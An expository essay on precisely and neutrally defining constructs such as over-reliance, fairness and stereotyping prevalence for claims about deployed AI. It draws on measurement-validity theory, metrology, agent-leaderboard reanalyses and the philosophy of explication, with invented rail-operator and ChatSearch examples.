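# Defining constructs for claims about deployed AI: precision, neutrality and shared interpretation

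## What a construct is and how it supports a claim

In AI evaluation, a construct is an abstract property, such as fairness, productivity or safety, that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators measure it through things they can observe, such as how many applicants from each group a tool shortlists, or how many minutes a clerk spends correcting the tool's output. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s wanted a way to defend tests of traits like anxiety. Political scientists later applied it to properties of states, like democracy.

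An evaluation of an AI system in use tends to end with a claim that contains an abstract word, such as "the tool is fair" or "the tool makes staff more productive". These are deployment claims, meaning statements about what a system does or will do where people use it, rather than how it scored on a test. A vendor may write such a claim, a buyer may rely on it, and a worker, auditor or regulator may read it years later. If they attach different meanings to "fair" or "productive", they can all accept the claim and still believe different things about the tool.

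Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, work through a hypothetical case. A publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees is hiring Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions. It has many applications and little time, so it considers a third-party tool that ranks applicants and predicts how well each would do in the job. Human resources (HR) staff can also ask a chatbot about individual candidates. The vendor promises faster and more consistent shortlisting.

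The operator's people have four other questions, which Holmes and colleagues map to four constructs. Productivity covers whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework. Over-reliance covers whether employees depend on it too much and lose critical skills. Accountability covers whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. Fairness and equity covers who consistently benefits from such systems and who absorbs the new risks.

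That mapping names each question but does not define it. Holmes and colleagues require more of constructs meant to support deployment claims. These constructs must be "collectively informed", which means that the people who choose the system, use it, are accountable for it or are affected by it have a say in them. Their descriptions must also be technically precise, neutral and unambiguous, so that different actors can reliably interpret the construct and the evaluation results in compatible ways.

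Holmes and colleagues assert this requirement but do not test it. Their rail operator is hypothetical, and they leave trials in real deployments to future work. They also do not specify how precise or neutral a description has to be. Most of the reasons for taking the requirement seriously come from an older literature on measurement, which they draw on only briefly.

### From a word to a number

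In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels, from a broad idea to a score. The first is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept (here, the systematized construct), the specific formulation that a researcher or group adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, by which they mean any systematic scoring procedure, and the fourth is the scores for particular cases. Researchers work down these levels to produce scores, and may go back up when a surprising score leads them to repair an indicator or revise the definition.

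Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the scheme to generative AI and separate a variable from the procedure that produces its values, both of which Adcock and Collier call an "indicator". The definition now includes the indicators, as observable variables, and a rule for combining them. The third level holds only the measurement instruments, such as classifiers, guidelines for human raters and scoring rules, and the fourth holds the measurements. In practice, a definition in their version must state which observable variables count and how to combine them before anybody builds a test.

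Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every sense of "demean". They narrow it to a few groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and then to linguistic patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The count of each pattern in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the counts is the extent of demeaning text in that output. They consider who should do the counting only after these steps. The candidates are sociolinguists, who know the patterns, members of the groups, who know what being demeaned is like, and crowdworkers, who cost the least.

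The same steps apply to "over-reliance". Holmes and colleagues do not define the word, but in their sketch of the rail case it might cover screeners who default to the top-ranked candidates under time pressure, chatbot summaries that frame how screeners see a candidate, and overrides that may or may not leave a record. The table below adds a definition, a procedure and figures, all invented for illustration.

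| Level | "Over-reliance" at the rail operator (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Trusting the top of the list by default; skipping the application itself; letting the chatbot's summary settle the matter; losing the skill to screen without help |
| Systematized construct | Following the tool when it places a candidate wrongly on or off the shortlist. A placing is wrong if experienced screeners who read the full application, without seeing the ranking, would decide the other way. Indicator: the share of wrong placings that the working screener follows |
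| Instrument | Two experienced screeners each read 200 past applications with the rankings hidden. Where both decide against the tool, its placing counts as wrong. The override log shows what the working screener did |
| Measurement | 40 wrong placings, of which the working screeners followed 26, or 65% |

Now suppose that two people at the operator object to the 65%. The training manager points out that staff had asked about losing critical skills, and nothing in the definition concerns skill. She would rather test how well screeners do without the tool, before it arrives and again six months later. An HR analyst objects that screeners often overrule the tool aloud in hiring meetings, but nobody enters it in the log. He finds in the meeting notes that this happened with 10 of the 26 candidates. The screeners therefore followed 16 of the 40 wrong placings, and the figure drops to 40%.

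The analyst accepts the definition but has found a fault in the instrument, which better records can fix. The worry is realistic, since Holmes and colleagues list whether overrides get recorded among the open questions in their case. The training manager disputes the choice of definition. She would be no happier with 40% than with 65%, and no data in the override log could resolve her objection.

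Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep these two kinds of dispute apart. In their account, a measurement is valid if its scores capture the systematized concept, and arguments about the background concept are important but separate. Wallach and colleagues call the two kinds of dispute conceptual and operational debates. In their example, a conceptual debate might begin when a member of one of the groups points out that the list of patterns omits a familiar one, calling people with disabilities "inspirational". An operational debate might begin when an auditor finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total. Wallach and colleagues also give a practical reason to write the definition down separately: users, policymakers and members of affected groups can argue with a definition, but few of them can argue with a classifier.

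Developers of AI tests often skip that step. Wallach and colleagues discuss StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both offer a high-level definition of a stereotype and appear to move directly from it to the test material. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of the word, and they may well have differed on, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. When a score from such a benchmark looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the problem lies in how a stereotype was defined or in how the test was built.

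The operator can answer its training manager by asking which definition suits its purpose. Adcock and Collier think it a mistake to argue that a word "really" means one thing, because people usually attach several plausible meanings to a background concept. If the operator has to decide whether screeners are catching the tool's errors in this hiring round, the definition in the table serves well. If it worries about who will be able to screen applicants in five years, the training manager's definition is better. It may need both, under different names. The choice is limited, because a definition outside the meanings people already attach to a word invites misunderstanding. Looking back on this work later, Adcock still holds that scholars should justify a definition by their goals and context, and should expect others with different goals to choose differently. Some choices depend more on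 values than on purposes, and those are harder to settle this way. Organisations can also follow set steps, such as interviews and workshops, to identify the candidate meanings before anyone chooses.

### What a score can be evidence for

A claim based on scores needs both a defined construct and evidence that the scores reflect it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account, and it addresses the problem that many traits have no unquestioned measure to check a test against.

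They imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' "tenseness" and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single figure proves much, but together they support the anxiety reading because a theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, including the near-zero correlations.

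Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network ("nomological" means relating to laws). They require the construct to be connected to observation somewhere in this network, through public steps of inference. If a construct is defined so loosely that no result could count against it, a claim to have measured it is empty.

Forty years later the psychologist Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two ways in which scores go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out an important part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores partly reflect something else. For example, difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject, and clues in the wording of questions can raise scores. Messick held that both threats operate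 in all assessments, so an evaluator has to ask how much of each is present. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) studies a new instance, in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. A candidate who copies the question to the assistant and submits its answer can earn the same marks as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI.

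Both threats are present at the rail operator. The measure in the table underrepresents the construct because it ignores the chatbot. A screener who corrects the ranking but takes every opinion from the chatbot's summaries would still score well.

The other threat arises with a simpler measure that a busy HR department might prefer, the override rate. Suppose that screeners in two regions each override the tool on 25 of 500 applications, or 5%. In the first region, the tool was wrong 25 times and the screeners caught every error, so nobody there is over-relying on it. In the second, the tool was wrong 100 times, and the screeners caught 25 of those errors and missed 75. The override rate depends on both how often the tool errs and how closely people check it, and we can't separate the two using the rate alone.

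Cronbach and Meehl rejected the idea that instruments themselves are valid or invalid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick likewise treated validity as a property of what scores mean, which depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions. For example, a 5% override rate is good evidence of how often screeners depart from the ranking but poor evidence of over-reliance.

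*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for AI evaluation on this view. It considers a hypothetical system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and two claims about that system. The first is that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The second is that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The paper judges the first claim reasonable because olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques. The second requires a much larger inference, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and an olympiad score provides little evidence about these.

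This argument rests on the content of the problems, not on an experiment, and its premise about undergraduate techniques is open to question because the olympiad is a contest for school pupils. But a sceptic could quickly settle the textbook claim by testing the system on the textbook. Salaudeen and colleagues call a directly measurable target like this a criterion, as distinct from a construct. If olympiad scores reliably predicted textbook scores, they would be useful for that purpose even if nobody could name the ability behind both. No single set of questions directly measures "mathematical reasoning", so to support a claim about it an evaluator has to show that the score captures the parts of reasoning, agrees with other measures of it and differs from measures of other things, such as memorisation. The objection to the inference would stand even if the system did reason like an expert,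 because the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

Salaudeen and colleagues compare claims of increasing breadth that people make from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest is that a system accurately answers multiple-choice questions of this kind. A broader claim is that it answers such questions accurately whether or not they are multiple choice, and the broadest is that AI has general reasoning that transfers beyond current human specialisms. The narrowest claim needs evidence that the questions cover the field and, if it is meant to apply in other settings, that the result carries over to them. The broadest would need something like a nomological network for AI constructs, which Salaudeen and colleagues say is still missing.

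Salaudeen and colleagues note that the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and co-authors dispute the view that validity belongs to interpretations, but that the professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse it. The view is useful for deployment claims because it requires people to state the claim explicitly. The 65% in the table may be sound evidence about certain screeners, one job and 200 past applications. "Our staff over-rely on AI" extends the claim to other people, other tools and perhaps other meanings of "over-rely", and each extension needs its own support.

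### Reading a claim compatibly

Holmes and colleagues want different actors to interpret results "in compatible ways" but do not define the phrase. A workable definition is that actors interpret a claim compatibly when they agree on what it means and what would count against it.

Cronbach and Meehl described what happens when people lack a shared interpretation of a construct. Suppose one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault on others, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test picks up repressed hostility will persuade the second person that it measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. More data of the same kind will only make both more certain. They concluded that whoever proposes a test must state the underlying theory clearly enough for others to accept or reject it, and that a user who rejects the theory must validate the test afresh.

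Agreement in this sense doesn't require agreement about whether a result is good enough. Suppose the HR director and a union representative both read that screeners followed the tool on 65% of its wrong placings. The director finds the figure tolerable because she believes that tired screeners made worse mistakes before they had the tool. The representative thinks that nobody should fill a safety-critical job this way and wants the tool withdrawn. They disagree about what to do, but they interpret the claim compatibly, because both would give up the figure if they learned that the two experienced readers had misjudged the applications, and neither thinks it describes a loss of skill.

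The training manager can read the 65% as they do and still think "over-reliance" is the wrong name for it. This works only if the definition is reported with the number. Without the definition, she and the director will each interpret the number using whatever part of the background concept comes to mind first.

People can also agree on a verdict while interpreting the claim in incompatible ways, and this is harder to notice. Suppose a later report to the board states only that "over-reliance is low". The director takes this to mean that screeners now catch most of the tool's errors, while the representative takes it to mean that they can still do the job without the tool. Both approve the report. Some months later, the tool is out of service for a week, and the screeners struggle to produce a shortlist without it. The representative now says the report was false. The director can produce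 the override log and say it was true. More data on overrides will not settle the dispute, because they never disagreed about overrides.

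## What a definition must specify to be precise

The report to the rail operator's board stated that "over-reliance is low" without specifying who relied on the tool, for which decisions, over what period, or how low the figure was. A definition of "over-reliance" fills only some of those gaps, because a claim also depends on what evaluators count and where they look. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template that covers more of them by putting every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". In one example, an evaluator measures a tutoring system's average (amount) performance (concept) on standardised questions (instances) from the Korean CSAT mathematics exam (population).

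The template extends Adcock and Collier's scheme, which covers the concept. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the other three slots deserve equal attention. An evaluator has to define each one, then choose a procedure for it, and then apply the procedure.

### Filling in the template

Their longer example is ChatSearch, a hypothetical search engine that answers in conversation. Red-teamers (testers who try to provoke bad behaviour) have found that its responses can stereotype or demean people. The product team now wants to measure the prevalence of stereotyping in ChatSearch's responses to queries from typical user interactions.

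Even the word "responses" needs a definition, because an annotator may see the response alone or with the query, and this can change the label. For example, "Yes, most of them are" looks harmless alone but may be harmful as an answer to some questions.

The choice of population can change the answer much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of typical queries concern social groups, and that ChatSearch stereotypes in 10% of its responses to those queries and 0.1% of its responses to everything else. Out of 100,000 typical queries, the 2,000 about social groups yield 200 stereotyping responses and the other 98,000 yield 98, so the prevalence is about 0.3%. If the team instead uses 1,000 red-team prompts, of which 900 concern social groups, the same system gives about 90 stereotyping responses, or 9%, which is about 30 times higher. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a team interested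 in typical use would "vastly overestimate" prevalence in this way.

The team can sometimes correct the mismatch statistically. If it knows that social groups come up in 2% of real traffic, it can weight the two kinds of prompt accordingly and get back to 0.3%. But this assumes that red-team prompts about social groups resemble ordinary queries about them. Since testers write red-team prompts to provoke, the 10% would probably be too high as well, and the team would do better to sample real queries.

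The red-team figure measures how often ChatSearch stereotypes when people try to make it do so, which might matter most to a team that expects hostile users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red-teaming as adversarial rather than representative of a population. A reader who sees only "9% of responses" cannot tell whether the figure comes from red-teaming or from a representative sample.

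A definition must also specify how the amount is measured. "Prevalence" might mean the share of responses that contain a stereotype, or the share of users who see at least one in a month. Suppose 0.3% of responses contain a stereotype, these responses occur at random, and each user makes 100 queries a month. The chance that a user sees none is 0.997 to the power of 100, or about 74%, so about 26% of users see at least one. A vendor could therefore correctly report a prevalence of 0.3% while a campaign group correctly reports 26%.

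Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues call it the target parameter and distinguish it from the estimator, the calculation that produces a number from a sample. If the team labels 5,000 random queries from March, the share it finds is an estimate of the estimand, which is the share among all of March's queries. The team cannot work out how far off its estimate might be until it has chosen an estimand.

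### What a claim about use adds

A deployment claim must also describe the system, and the model's name is rarely enough. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) studies agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It defines what is being evaluated as the whole configuration: the base model, the prompts and control logic, the tools and permitted actions, the stopping rule, the budget, and the means of checking the agent's work. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the same model, o4-mini, succeeded on 42.1% of first attempts at telecom tasks in one run setting and 98.9% in another.

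Other recent work draws a similar boundary. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing enterprise AI systems, lists eight components of a system under test and counts the system as identified only once evaluators have specified all eight. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, indexes each score by the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Changing the computing budget or the software around a model can change its score even when the model stays the same.

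Many deployment claims also imply a comparison. "The tool makes screeners more productive" means more productive than they would be under some alternative. The trial guidelines define a randomised trial of AI as one in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI access and compare the outcomes. At the rail operator, "without" could mean reading every application by hand, using the old keyword filter, or using whatever chatbot the screeners have on their phones. A tool that saves an hour compared with reading by hand might save no time compared with using the chatbot.

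A definition must specify the period it covers because people and conditions change once a system is in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about automated driving, and argues that evaluators of deployed systems should ask which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with which assumptions. Screeners may check every ranking in their first week and hardly any six months later, so a figure for "over-reliance" needs to state the dates it covers.

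Finally, a definition must specify who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded or a response counts as a stereotype. The judge might be an expert, a user, an automatic test or another AI model. The table below fills in all eight items for ChatSearch, with invented details. The last column lists choices that another evaluator could reasonably make and that could each change the number.

| What to specify | One ChatSearch claim | A different choice |
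|---|---|---|
| Amount | Share of responses | Share of users who see at least one in a month |
| Concept | Text that matches a written list of stereotyping patterns | Text that annotators consider stereotyping in their own judgement |
| Instances | Each response together with its query | Each response alone |
| Population | A random sample of US users' queries | Prompts written by red-teamers |
| System configuration | The model, instructions, search index and content filter in the 1 March release | The same model without the filter |
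| Comparison condition | The previous release, on the same queries | An ordinary list of search results |
| Time period | March | The first day after release |
| Who decides | A majority of three trained linguists | An AI judge |

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) offers a test for whether such a list is complete. It counts a quantity as well defined if assessors could, at least in principle, determine it in a way that would make them sure to agree on the answer. A practical way to pass the test is to describe a study that would settle the matter, even if nobody carries it out. For the ChatSearch claim, three linguists would label the response to every query that US users made in March, and then label what the previous release would have returned for the same queries. If two people at the company would design different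 studies, they have not yet agreed on the quantity.

### Why more data cannot repair a loose definition

In metrology, the science of measurement, definitional uncertainty is the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the JCGM (a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies), describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. Any change in the detail of the definition changes the definitional uncertainty.

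*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) shows that even defining a person's height requires assumptions. People usually mean the length from the soles of the feet to the top of the head when the person is standing. Whether hair and shoes count depends on the purpose, and a workspace designer may well want to include them. For a wheelchair user, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height.

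Once the definition is settled, repeating a measurement reduces error. Jacobs and Wallach write each height reading as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error in reading n. If the ruler has no systematic bias, the errors cancel out and the average of many readings converges on h. This works only if h is the same for every reading. Suppose half of a clinic's nurses measure a patient barefoot, at 170 cm, and half measure her in shoes that add 3 cm. The average settles near 171.5 cm, which is her height under neither definition. With a typical reading error of 1 cm, going from 100 readings to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the average from about 0.1 cm to 0.01 cm, but doesn't move the average toward either height.

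*A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) discusses the same problem in measuring the "diameter" of a bore, a drilled hole that is never perfectly round. A micrometer measures the distance between two points, a coordinate measuring machine finds the circle that best fits many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in. The three results differ, and better instruments would not make them agree, because each measures a different quantity that the word "diameter" allows. Similarly, if one ChatSearch team labelled responses alone and another also read the queries, ten times the data would make each team's figure more precise but would not make the two figures agree.

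A loose definition can cause harm when a system acts on the resulting measurement. Jacobs and Wallach cite an example that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit. The system measured a claimant's monthly income as the total wages received in a one-month period, which began when the person made the claim. Someone with a monthly wage of £1,000 might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. The system could then calculate her monthly income as £2,000 and cut her benefit for May. If her next wage came on 30 May, the system would record no income for the following period.

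Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a measurement error that the system did not account for. The definition is also at fault, because "monthly income" can mean the money that arrives in a given month or the pay for a month's work. The payment records were correct, and more detailed records would have shown the same £2,000.

Adding detail can make a definition more precise, but it also creates more to define and measure. Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, considers a metal rod that lengthens as it warms. A laboratory can leave temperature out of the definition and accept a larger uncertainty, or it can define the quantity as "length at 20 °C". The narrower definition allows a more exact result, but the laboratory must then measure the temperature too and correct for any difference from 20 °C. Temperature may depend on other conditions, which the laboratory must also choose to specify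 or leave out. Similarly, an AI evaluator who narrows "over-reliance" to "over-reliance under time pressure" must define and measure time pressure.

Some fields have agreed on the minimum a definition must specify. *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion* (2020), which gives guidance for clinical laboratories, requires at least the biological system (such as blood or urine), the component (such as glucose), the kind of property (such as concentration) and the unit. For some quantities, it also requires the method and the conditions, such as the temperature when measuring enzymes. AI evaluation has no equivalent minimum that everyone follows.

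How much detail a definition needs depends on the decision it informs. Phillips and colleagues accept "diameter" without further detail for work that needs little accuracy, and want more only where the ambiguity would matter. Suppose that ChatSearch's managers will release it if fewer than 1% of responses contain stereotypes. If annotators who see the queries find 0.4% and those who don't find 0.3%, the managers can leave open whether annotators should see the queries, because both results are below the limit. If the limit were 0.35%, they would have to specify this, because it would determine whether they release ChatSearch.

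The decision can also show which definition to choose. In Mari's example, a piston has to slide through a cylinder. The cylinder's inner diameter should be defined by its narrowest point and the piston's outer diameter by its widest, because comparing the two shows whether the piston will fit. An average diameter would be just as precise but wouldn't show this.

### Definition and noise on agent leaderboards

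Leaderboards rank AI agents by score, and buyers may use the ranking to judge which agent is better. But a gap between two agents may depend on what the evaluators chose to measure, or it may be too small to distinguish from chance. These two problems look alike from the ranking alone, but Huang's reanalysis of the public records behind several leaderboards makes it possible to separate them.

AgentRewardBench is a collection of records of agents attempting web tasks, with each attempt labelled a success or failure by human experts and automatic judges. Huang analysed 1,302 of these records from four agents. The agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first by those of an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. All three models are now old, but the problem does not depend on the models. The AI judge's labels gave a success rate 7.9 percentage points above the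 experts' figure. A different kind of automatic checker gave a rate 8.6 points below it and rejected 42% of the attempts that the experts had accepted.

The shifts of about 8 points in the overall success rate are better evidence than the change of winner that the judges were not measuring the same thing. With the benchmarks weighted equally, experts put Claude at 30.0% and GPT-4o at 27.6%. The uncertainty around each figure is larger than the gap between them, so the winner could have changed for many reasons.

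Whether this is a problem of definition depends on the claim. If the claim specifies success as experts judge it, the AI judge is an instrument with a known error. Huang corrected most of that error using records that had both kinds of label, after which both automatic methods gave average success rates within 0.1 points of the experts' 27.8%. If a leaderboard reports only "success", readers don't know which quantity the score estimates, and nobody can correct it.

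The number of attempts is more clearly a matter of definition. Huang scored four agent configurations on tau2-bench using both pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@4, which counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. Scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher under pass@4. Both measures are valid, but they suit different uses. A programmer who can run tests on four attempts and keep the one that works may want pass@4. An airline passenger who calls to change a flight gets one attempt, and a failed attempt might leave her with the wrong booking.

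Which agent is best also depends on how much a buyer would pay for a higher success rate, so a definition of "best agent" must specify that amount. Among the same four configurations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, but o4-mini became the better choice for a buyer who would give up slightly more than 5 percentage points of success to save a dollar per task.

Sampling noise is a separate matter, and Huang found a lot of it in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. He compared the top ten submissions in all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, he estimated the gap with every repository weighted equally and calculated a 95% interval around it. He named a winner only if the interval excluded zero and the gap was at least 2 points. Of the 45 comparisons, 39 remained unresolved, five had a stable winner, and one depended on how the repositories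 were weighted. When he corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, every interval included zero.

More tasks would narrow those intervals and probably settle some of the 39 pairs. They might not settle all of them, because Huang also leaves a pair unresolved if the gap is below 2 points, however precisely he can estimate it. More tasks also cannot show whether each repository should count equally. Switching to equal weights moved 31 of the 45 gaps by at least 2 points, and a buyer whose code resembles one of the repositories might reasonably want a third weighting.

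### How often benchmark designers define their constructs

Readers can look up what a benchmark is meant to measure only if its designers defined it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often they do. The review began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and an AI model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined what it set out to measure, which tasks and scores it used, and what evidence it offered.

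A review of benchmark papers found that 78.2% defined the construct they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the construct, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a definition that the reviewers considered widely agreed. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

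Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That average covers 30 questions, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on whether a definition was contested, which seems one of the harder things to judge. The 47.8% is best read as roughly half. The review covers academic benchmarks, most of which test capabilities, and vendors' claims about deployed products may be better or worse.

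Holmes and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise partly because some evaluators borrow labels such as "reasoning" or "helpfulness" from model tuning and treat their meaning as self-evident. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the construct precisely and operationally, state which aspects of it they leave out, and measure its components separately. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest saying what the construct excludes, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

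### Whether precision changes the subject

An evaluator can specify everything in the table above and still measure something that nobody cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework does not help people decide what to measure or what to do with the result. A more serious worry is that, in seeking precision, evaluators replace people's broad concerns about fairness or safety with something exact enough to count, and no longer address the original concerns.

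In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described explication, a method of replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept has to meet four requirements. It must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, have explicit rules of use, and be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps people to state general laws. It should also be simple.

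Carnap's example was replacing "warmer" with "temperature", as Pinder (2018) recounts in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. When one thing feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher. Thermometers provide exact rules for using the new concept, which also appears in simple laws about gases.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject instead of solving problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Everyday concepts serve many purposes, and a scientific replacement serves only a few of them. If one person finds a plate warm and another finds it cold, we may wonder whether it is really either. A thermometer reading does not explain why the question puzzled us. In practice, too, a landlord who proves that a room is at 20 °C has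 not answered a tenant who complains that the stone floor feels cold.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. A bacteriologist who cuts her samples with a microtome, a tool for very thin slices, is not, he argued, evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, supports Carnap's method but finds this reply inadequate, because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's enquirer has one about the ordinary concept.

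Maher's defence is that an exact concept can help answer the ordinary question in three ways. First, trying to write an exact version of a sentence often reveals that the original was incomplete. For example, trying to state exactly the seemingly obvious claim that seeing a black raven makes "all ravens are black" more probable shows that it depends on what else one already knows, which the original sentence does not mention. Second, if the exact and ordinary concepts agree in other cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree in this one. Third, people may be able to translate an argument about the exact concept back into ordinary terms and see whether it still convinces them.

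Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, side with Strawson. They argue that if the exact concept differs much from the ordinary one, results about it don't carry over, and if it differs very little, it is hard to see what anyone gains by introducing it. They add that a vague concept isn't defective if it meets the needs of the people who use it.

The dilemma is a weaker objection to definitions for deployment claims than to philosophical arguments. A buyer and a vendor who define "productive" usually need a number that they both read in the same way, which the ordinary word can't provide, rather than a solution to a puzzle about the word. Even a small difference between the defined concept and the ordinary one can then be useful, if it settles cases that the ordinary word leaves open. Maher's first point applies especially well here, because a manager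 who tries to write down exactly what "the tool saves time" means will soon have to ask whose time it saves and compared with what, and she learns something from this even if she discards the definition.

An exact definition may still be too far from the original worry to address it.

Pinder argues that Strawson's charge holds when people replace the ordinary concept altogether and the new one no longer gives rise to the problem they started with. It fails when they keep both concepts and explain how the two are related, or when they never had a question about the ordinary concept. Astronomers redefined "planet" after they found Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, and their definition excluded both. Pinder considers this legitimate because they wanted a sound classification of objects in space, not an explanation of what people ordinarily mean by the word.

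Pinder also suggests a broader reading of fruitfulness, in which a concept is fruitful if it serves the purpose for which people introduced it. Evaluators need something like this, because a definition of "over-reliance" at one company will not produce general laws. Brun (2016) would not call such a definition an explication, since he reserves that word for work that advances a theory, not for making terms more exact for purely practical reasons. The four requirements are still a useful checklist. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses them to compare rival definitions of intelligence without assuming that one must be correct. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) draws on the wider field of conceptual engineering, the critical study and improvement of concepts, to justify the choice of metrics in AI impact assessments.

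Similarity is the requirement evaluators are most likely to neglect, and they can test for it. Pinder describes how the philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested whether a formula for "explanatory power" matched the ordinary idea. Participants watched balls being drawn from one of two urns and rated how well each urn would explain the draws. Schupbach compared their ratings with several formulas and found that one came closest on average. An evaluator could similarly ask the people who raised a concern to judge a dozen real cases, then check where the definition gives a different answer.

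At the rail operator, this would probably reveal the training manager's worry about lost skills. The operator could then keep "over-reliance" as the name for the broad concern and report the 65% under a narrower name, such as "wrong placings followed". It could also state that nobody has tested whether the screeners can still do the job unaided, so the training manager knows her question is unanswered.

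## What neutrality means for a value-laden construct

"Wrong placings followed" is narrower and more neutral than "over-reliance". "Over" means "too much", so readers learn that something is wrong before they see a number. A vendor might call the same 65% "user trust", which sounds like an achievement.

Holmes and colleagues ask for neutral descriptions of constructs, but "neutral" can mean at least three things here. It can mean that the wording doesn't push readers towards an answer, that the definition doesn't decide the result before anyone measures anything, or that the definition contains no value judgements. With some effort, an organisation can get close to the first two, but any definition of a construct such as fairness will contain value judgements.

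### Wording that pushes the reader

The General Social Survey asks American adults whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1984 its researchers began giving different wordings of the question to randomly chosen parts of the sample. Smith, in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), reported that 24.6% of people asked about "welfare" said "too little", compared with 64.0% of those asked about "assistance to the poor". In 1985 the figures were 19.3% and 64.7%. Because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, prior differences in opinion between the groups are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

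Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found the same effect in all 15 surveys of that period, with an average gap of 43.7 percentage points. AP-NORC (2020) gives similar figures for 2014, when 62% wanted more spent on assistance to the poor and 19% wanted more spent on welfare. Smith warned in the earlier paper that a politician who saw only the "welfare" figure might decide that public assistance was safe to cut.

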